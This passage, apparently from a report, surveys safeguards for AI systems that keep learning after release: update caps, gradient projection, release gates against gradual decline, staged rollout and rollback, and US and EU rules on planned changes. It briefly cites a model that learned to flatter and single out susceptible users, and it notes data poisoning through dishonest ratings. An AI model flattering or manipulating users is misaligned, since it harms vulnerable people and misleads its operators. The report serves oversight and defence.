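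The cap limits repairs as much as damage. If the old version always got a certain request wrong, the blend can get it right at most 10% of the time. Long answers are also a problem, because a single token can change the direction of an answer. If a language model took each token from the new version with a probability of 1%, about 95% of 300-token answers would contain at least one token from that version. The operator could blend whole answers instead, but that amounts to sending a share $\alpha$ of requests to the new version.

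The cap also has to be measured from a fixed starting point. If each new version combines 10% of the update with 90% of the previous version, the original version's guaranteed share after ten updates is only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

### Protecting weights or directions of change

An operator can instead freeze some of the weights. The Oxford group suggests separating stable components, which would hold safety behaviour, from plastic ones that learn after deployment. It describes this as an undeveloped idea, and current models have no such division.

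Adapters are the nearest common practice, because they leave the original weights fixed and the operator can undo their effects by removing them. But fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the output also depends on the adapter. In the driving experiments by Li and colleagues, adapters alone cut one planner's score by more than half. A separate, frozen filter for dangerous requests would be easier to keep stable, but it wouldn't help with the quality of ordinary answers, and it would go out of date like any other fixed system.

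Gradient projection protects directions instead of particular weights. Let $g$ be the gradient for the new data and $g_p$ the gradient for a set of protected examples. If the two conflict, so that $g\cdot g_p$ is negative, training replaces $g$ with

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot g_p}{|g_p|^2}\,g_p.$$

This removes the part of the step that would raise the protected loss. Because $g'\cdot g_p=0$, a very small step leaves the average loss on the protected examples unchanged. But real steps are larger and the loss is curved, so small errors build up over thousands of steps.

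The guarantee also covers only the average loss. Suppose 95% of the protected examples are common cases and 5% are rare. A step that lowers the loss on common cases by 0.01 and raises it on rare cases by 0.19 leaves the average unchanged, since $0.95\times0.01=0.05\times0.19$. An operator could protect a separate gradient for each group, but would need examples from every group, and each added group would leave less room for learning.

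The results so far are mixed. Projection preserved one of the two driving planners almost perfectly, but the other lost nearly a quarter of its score. A-GEM, which projects gradients in this way, did no better than plain retraining at preventing negative flips in the malware study.

### How small losses get through a release gate

Users care about the quality of a system's answers, which limits on weights and probabilities control only indirectly. A release gate tests the answers directly. Because of sampling noise, however, the gate has to allow small apparent losses in quality, and losses small enough to pass can add up over successive updates, as they can over a series of A/B tests.

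Suppose a system gets 90% of cases right, the gate allows a loss of up to 2 points, and ten updates in a row each lose 1 point. If the gate compares each update with its predecessor, all ten pass and the system ends at 80%. The third update would fail if the gate compared it with the original system, because the total loss would be 3 points. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, ten updates would take about two days.

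Removing the tolerance isn't practical for a small group. If a group's true error rate is 10% under both versions, the operator needs about 450 labelled cases from each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing an update that bad. Ruling out a 1-point loss takes about 11,000 from each. A group that makes 50 requests a day would take 18 days to supply the 900 cases for the first test and well over a year to supply the 22,000 for the second. The smallest groups therefore get the widest tolerances, which leave the most room for gradual decline.

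In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this gradual decline, which they called bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug can be acceptably close to the last while the treatments get steadily worse. They simulated a diagnostic program judged by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lost no more than 5 points on the other.

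In one simulation, the developer exploited that rule by alternating which of two measures got worse. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. Any single proposal looked like a fair trade, but after two of them both measures had fallen. In another simulation, proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity; specificity was nearly identical.

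| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline | Improvement, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the previous version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original version prevented bio-creep, but in the second simulation this rule let the program lose much of its gains, because an update can be far worse than the previous version and still beat the original. Only the final rule did well in both simulations.

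That rule also limits errors over time. The developer has to show that a new version is acceptable against each approved version in turn, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. Each series of tests uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again once the series is far enough in the past. In these simulations, the budget limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 rounds. A variant of the rule adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

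The extra caution delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, the rule averaged 75.3% sensitivity over the whole period, while comparing each proposal with the last version averaged 77.1%. Feng, Emerson and Simon warn that neither this rule nor its variant can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

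The rule's main weakness is that it assumes a constant population. In a further simulation, the ranking of the models kept changing over time, so poor updates looked better at certain moments. Sensitivity ended at 63% under the rule, compared with 77% when the original model was left in place. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping the old versions and running them on current cases, but the results may not hold next month.

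### Testing on the same data again and again

Labelled cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to test one update after another on the same set. They learn something about that set from each result. An update that passes by luck becomes the starting point for the next one, and over time the system can adapt to chance patterns in the test data.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated how reusing test data can lead to the approval of harmful updates. They started from the best possible model, so every change was harmful. A developer proposed 50 changes and learned only whether each had passed a test on the same 100 cases. When a change passed, the developer made further changes in the same direction. Each test had a 10% chance of passing a harmful change, but the chance of approving at least one of the 50 was 75%.

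The gate also indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

The standard remedy is to make every test strict enough to account for every sequence of passes and failures the developer might have seen. Each pass or failure leads to a different next proposal, so 15 rounds contain $2^{15}-1=32{,}767$ possible tests. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, which is so strict that many good updates fail.

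Feng, Pennello and colleagues made the correction for repeated testing less conservative. Their methods pass the unused error allowance from an approved update to later tests and account for the similarity between successive models. For the most effective method, the developer also writes down a plan for future updates in advance, and the method uses the similarity between the planned and actual models. All the methods kept the chance of approving any bad update within 10%. In a simulation with mostly good proposals and 800 test cases, the standard correction approved 2 updates on average, while the new methods approved 5 or more. The final AUC was 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the standard correction.

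These guarantees hold only if the gate reveals nothing but pass or fail. A team that studies its scores by category or reads the failed answers learns far more from each test, so the guarantees no longer cover what it does next. Fresh test cases avoid the problem, but they are hardest to find for rare groups.

### Requiring confidence before each change

A stricter gate keeps the current version unless the evidence for a new one is strong. Thomas and colleagues developed such a gate for reinforcement learning. The operator chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an acceptable risk $\delta$. The method then works as follows:

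1. It sets aside four fifths of the recorded interactions for testing.
2. It uses the remaining fifth to find one promising new policy.
3. It uses the test data to calculate a lower bound on how well that policy would perform.
4. It returns the policy if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

The third step estimates how a policy would perform before anyone has used it. It does this by reweighting what happened under the old one:

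$$\hat\rho=R\,\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

$R$ is the total reward from one recorded interaction. If the old policy chose a successful action 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 60% of the time, that success counts three times.

With $\delta$ at 5%, Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid puzzle, a simulated car that must climb out of a valley, and an advertising task based on a large company's data. In the car task, the most cautious calculation of the bound needed 900 recorded runs before it could improve the policy, or 400 with the blending described earlier. A less cautious calculation based on an approximation needed as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of the approved policies in the car task performed worse than the minimum, and none did in the other two tasks.

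This estimate would be much harder to make for language models, because the ratios between the new and old models' probabilities multiply across every token. If each of 300 tokens is 5% more likely under the new model, the answer gets a weight of more than two million. A handful of records would then determine the estimate.

The guarantee also applies to one update at a time. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ updates from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, which is about four days on Cursor's cycle. Keeping the total risk at 5% for a year would require a $\delta$ of about 0.003%, and therefore far more data for each update. The version Thomas and colleagues recommend in practice also reuses old test data.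 They expect the resulting bias to be small, but it weakens the formal guarantee.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind covers only average reward. The update in the opening example, which helped common cases but doubled the errors on rare ones, would satisfy it. If the reward is users' approval, a model that had learned to flatter susceptible users would also satisfy it. The operator could require a separate guarantee for each group and use a reward that doesn't depend on approval, but would then need to collect enough evidence for every group.

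Like the approval rules for medical software, the method assumes the world stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) relaxes this assumption by letting the system decline to answer. The operator sets a penalty for declining, on the same scale as the loss from a wrong answer. Feng's method tries many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked recently. If performance keeps dropping, it learns to decline more often.

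Feng proved that the average loss then stays below the loss assigned to declining plus a chosen margin, as long as the world changes only a limited amount between rounds. If declining counts as a loss of 0.20 and the margin is 0.05, the average loss is at most 0.25, even if every proposed update is bad. However, a system in a fast-changing setting may answer very few cases. The method also needs correct labels for a fresh sample of cases in every round, and it declines at random rather than on the cases it is most likely to get wrong. A rare group could therefore still receive bad answers while the average stays within the limit.

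### Staged rollout and rollback

No gate catches every bad update, so operators also limit the damage from those that pass. In a shadow test, the new version processes live requests while users still see the old version's answers. In a staged rollout, a small share of users get the new version first. If something goes wrong, a rollback restores the old version.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) combined these steps in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. The arm had separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each module, the researchers prepared six sound upgrades and eight faulty ones. The faults included requesting more permissions than necessary, moving the arm more aggressively and removing a function needed for recovery.

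Under the governed process, every upgrade went through compatibility checks, isolated tests and a shadow test before it could control the arm. The system then monitored the upgrade and could roll it back. The researchers compared this process with installing every upgrade at once and with never upgrading. The table gives averages over 15 runs for the last of six rounds.

| | No upgrades | Every upgrade installed | Governed upgrades |
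|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is an installed upgrade that leads to unsafe behaviour. Governance cut these by 60 points, to zero, but the governed process completed 5.5 points fewer tasks than installing every upgrade. This difference could be chance ($p=0.094$). Installing every upgrade gained 7.4 points over installing none, while the governed process gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. The safety result is much clearer than the effect on completed tasks, and these figures don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that governance preserves most of the benefit of upgrading.

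The stages caught different faults. The first checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 sound ones. Of the problems found in the next two stages, 40% appeared only in the shadow test. Isolated tests missed every case in which a module kept retrying a failed action, because this happened only with live timing.

Rollback was less dependable, restoring safe operation in about 80% of attempts when the researchers disturbed the arm's sensors, motors or surroundings after an upgrade. An upgrade can itself make rollback harder. In one of their illustrations, a new grasping module skips an alignment check that the recovery procedure relied on. They recommend testing, before installing an upgrade, whether the system can recover from it.

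These results come from a favourable setting. The researchers planted the faults and designed the checks around the same categories of fault. The simulator could also restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm might be holding something when that happens. The upgrades did not come from user feedback, so the experiment tests the release process rather than learning after deployment.

A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches, but it does little to reveal harm to small groups of users. If a service with 10,000 requests a day sends 1% of them to the new version, a group that makes 0.5% of the requests will reach that version about once every two days. A shadow test can run the new version on all 50 of the group's daily requests without exposing anyone to its answers. But because users never see those answers, the operator gets no reactions to them and has to pay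 someone to check whether they are right.

Rollback is also harder for a system that learns from its users. Restoring old weights doesn't remove the feedback people gave the faulty version, and the next round of training may use it. The operator has to find and exclude those records, along with any notes the faulty version saved to memory. If a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks, a system that updates every five hours has gone through 67 versions, and returning to the last sound one discards every improvement since.

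## Legal rules for systems that change after approval

Most operators decide for themselves whether to use release gates, staged rollouts or any other limit on updates, but in medicine a company usually needs outside approval before it can sell diagnostic software. Approval traditionally applied to one fixed version, which suits an X-ray machine better than a model that changes every month. Under similar rules in the United States and the European Union, a company can now describe future changes in advance, and the approval covers those changes too.

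### Change plans in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a product's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the product itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA's 2025 reissue of that guidance is the current version. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan has three parts:

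1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and of all the changes together.

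The guidance is only advice, but a company has to follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

One of the FDA's examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. An update that meets both conditions needs no new application. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the company must apply again before claiming that ability, because the plan contained no test for it.

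In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks companies to consider which high-risk groups they will test, how they will notice changes in those groups' results after release, and what they will do if they discover a high-risk group they hadn't recognised. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which helps prevent bio-creep. The FDA notes that not all of these points apply to every product, and the guidance sets no minimum number of test cases per group.

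Suppose a company retrains software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder, and the software then works better for some children. If the plan didn't cover that improvement, the company needs a new authorisation to put it on the label. If the software instead got worse for those children, the decline might go undetected, because the company would have to test the software separately on them to find it.

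The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous ones, but treats them as more complex and suggests that companies set firm boundaries on what the software may change. It also asks how a company will stop people from maliciously adding or deleting training data. In the 2024 text, the FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version, "if applicable", and Brown and Szewczyk list rollback criteria among the contents of a plan under the August 2025 version. The FDA also asks in the 2024 text whether the company will rerun old patient data on the new model and report clinically meaningful differences, which would reveal many negative flips.

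The rules allow automatic learning, but the guidance doesn't show that any authorised device learns this way. It doesn't state how many authorised devices have a plan, or identify any that learns continuously. All six of its worked examples are hypothetical, and in each the manufacturer makes the changes.

Medical products built on generative models, such as chatbots, may get their own rules. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to monitor these products after sale, among other questions. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments offered widely varying advice.

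### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and AI in products that need an independent safety assessment, including most diagnostic software. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

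Article 15 contains one of the four provisions that matter most for a system that keeps learning. It requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. This clearly covers a model that trains on its own mistakes. It fits disparity amplification less well, where the harm comes from data the system never receives.

Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning, where appropriate. Dishonest ratings would presumably count as poisoning if the system trains on them, even when they come from ordinary accounts. The Act doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

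Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or a change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented. This is close to the American plan, although the Act gives much less detail about what the documents should contain.

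Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that they can check whether it still complies.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) give the new dates for high-risk systems:

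| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, including some harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

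Until August 2028, diagnostic software remains subject mainly to the EU's older medical device law, which already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act's medical rules could also be relaxed before they take effect, because the July amendment lets the European Commission limit individual requirements where product law gives equivalent protection.

The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when its rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether years of monthly retraining would count as a change of design.

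The Act also leaves unclear which systems "continue to learn". Its preamble describes them as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A model that engineers retrain and release each month may not fit that description. Its provider could still plan the changes in advance, because the definition of a substantial modification covers all high-risk systems, but might argue that the duty on feedback loops doesn't apply.

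### A diagnostic model that improves on average

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest scans and retrains it every month. It tests each update on 5,000 newly checked scans, of which 50 show a rare condition. One update raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91%. Among the 50 rare cases, the new version misses seven that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. The detection rate for the rare condition therefore falls from 80% (40 cases) to 70% (35 cases).

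In both regimes, the result depends mainly on whether the company's documents include a separate pass mark for the rare condition. The table assumes that the AI Act's rules for medical devices have started to apply.

| What the company measures | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Only overall accuracy | The update passes, and only later monitoring might reveal the decline | The company would probably treat the update as a planned change, and only later monitoring might reveal the decline |
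| Detection of the rare condition, which must not fall significantly | The update passes, because the fall could be chance | The same |
| Detection of the rare condition, with proof that any loss is under 5 points | The update fails, and the company can't release it under the plan | The update falls outside the planned performance, so the company must fix it or may need a new assessment |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so an ordinary 5% test wouldn't flag it. The update would pass even if the company tested the rare condition separately.

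Under the rule in the third row, the company bears the burden of proof, but harmless updates would usually fail too. If the two versions disagree on 18% of rare cases, as they do here, the company needs about 450 such cases to give an equally good update an 80% chance of passing. Collecting them would take nine months at 50 a month. The company could collect rare cases from more hospitals or retrain less often. It could also reuse old test cases, but the FDA asks how companies will prevent the bias this can introduce.

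FDA reviewers can refuse to authorise an update plan that ignores a particular medical condition. Under their guidance, companies should show that an update hasn't damaged abilities it wasn't meant to change. The plan should therefore include a test for the condition if the system is labelled as detecting it. If the system is labelled only as flagging "abnormal" scans, the condition may be one of hundreds of causes, and nobody may have thought to count it separately.

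Article 43 of the EU's AI Act may provide a second safeguard, because it exempts changes in performance only if the provider determined them in advance. Companies do not plan for their products to miss more cases, so a decline that breached the Act's accuracy requirements could be a substantial modification even if the retraining was planned. That reading seems more natural than one that exempts any result of planned retraining. But the company would still have to discover the decline before it could know that it needed a new assessment.

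The duty on feedback loops would help with only some causes of lost accuracy. If doctors trust the software and its missed cases enter the next month's training data labelled as healthy, that is the kind of loop Article 15 describes. But the model may have become less accurate on rare cases because training made it more accurate on common ones. That involves no loop, so the company's other duties, such as managing risks and using representative data, would matter more.

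Monitoring after sale would probably catch a large decline, but slowly, because a patient whose scan the software wrongly clears may not learn of the mistake for months. The earlier study of veterans' surgery found fairness drift only by examining groups separately over many years. Both regimes are therefore much better at enforcing a company's commitments than at ensuring that those commitments are the right ones.

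### The gap for general-purpose assistants

In the United States, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on the use its company intends, so answering people's questions about their symptoms doesn't by itself make it one. The EU's high-risk category also depends largely on intended purpose. Neither regime would have required approval for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, and neither would require it for a similar update to a general assistant today.

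In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These additional duties concern large-scale harm, so they probably wouldn't cover a fall in quality for speakers of an uncommon language. The July amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole authority over most assistants that come from the same company or group as their model, though specialised national regulators keep authority over some uses. This clarifies who enforces the rules, but it doesn't extend the duty on feedback loops to ordinary assistants.

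The EU's ban on harmful manipulation comes closer to covering the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where a model learned to single out susceptible users. It applies to systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation and are likely to cause significant harm. A system can be banned for having this effect even if nobody intended it. However, the listed vulnerabilities don't include a tendency to depend on a chatbot.

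Critics argue that regulation relies too heavily on checks before release. *Position*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that a safe model that keeps learning could become unsafe if users poison its data or it loses its safety training. It suggests monitoring after release and rules for whole systems and companies as well as for models. Most of its authors work for a company that such rules would affect, which makes their support for broader oversight more notable. But the paper discusses continual learning only briefly and mostly as a future issue, and it says the right response depends on how developers implement it.

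The paper also responds to the objection that the underlying model still matters most, saying that its proposals are meant to add to existing checks, not replace them. In response to a second objection, it concedes that some of the proposals face serious practical, legal and technical barriers, some of which may be insurmountable.

Defenders of lighter regulation can argue that delays cause harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a badly designed framework, whether too strict or too loose, could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the costs, and its letter concerns medical products. Delay is also a concern for assistants, because a company may need to correct a harmful update within hours.

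A stronger objection is that medical change plans wouldn't transfer well to AI assistants. The plans work because a device has a stated purpose and the company can list a few specific changes and test each one. An assistant has millions of uses, and nobody can write pass marks for all of them. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change to a chatbot, but a much weaker one against narrower duties, such as telling users when the model changes, keeping old versions for comparison, and publishing results for a fixed set of languages and subjects. Companies could meet those duties without waiting for permission, and outsiders could check for declines the companies had missed.
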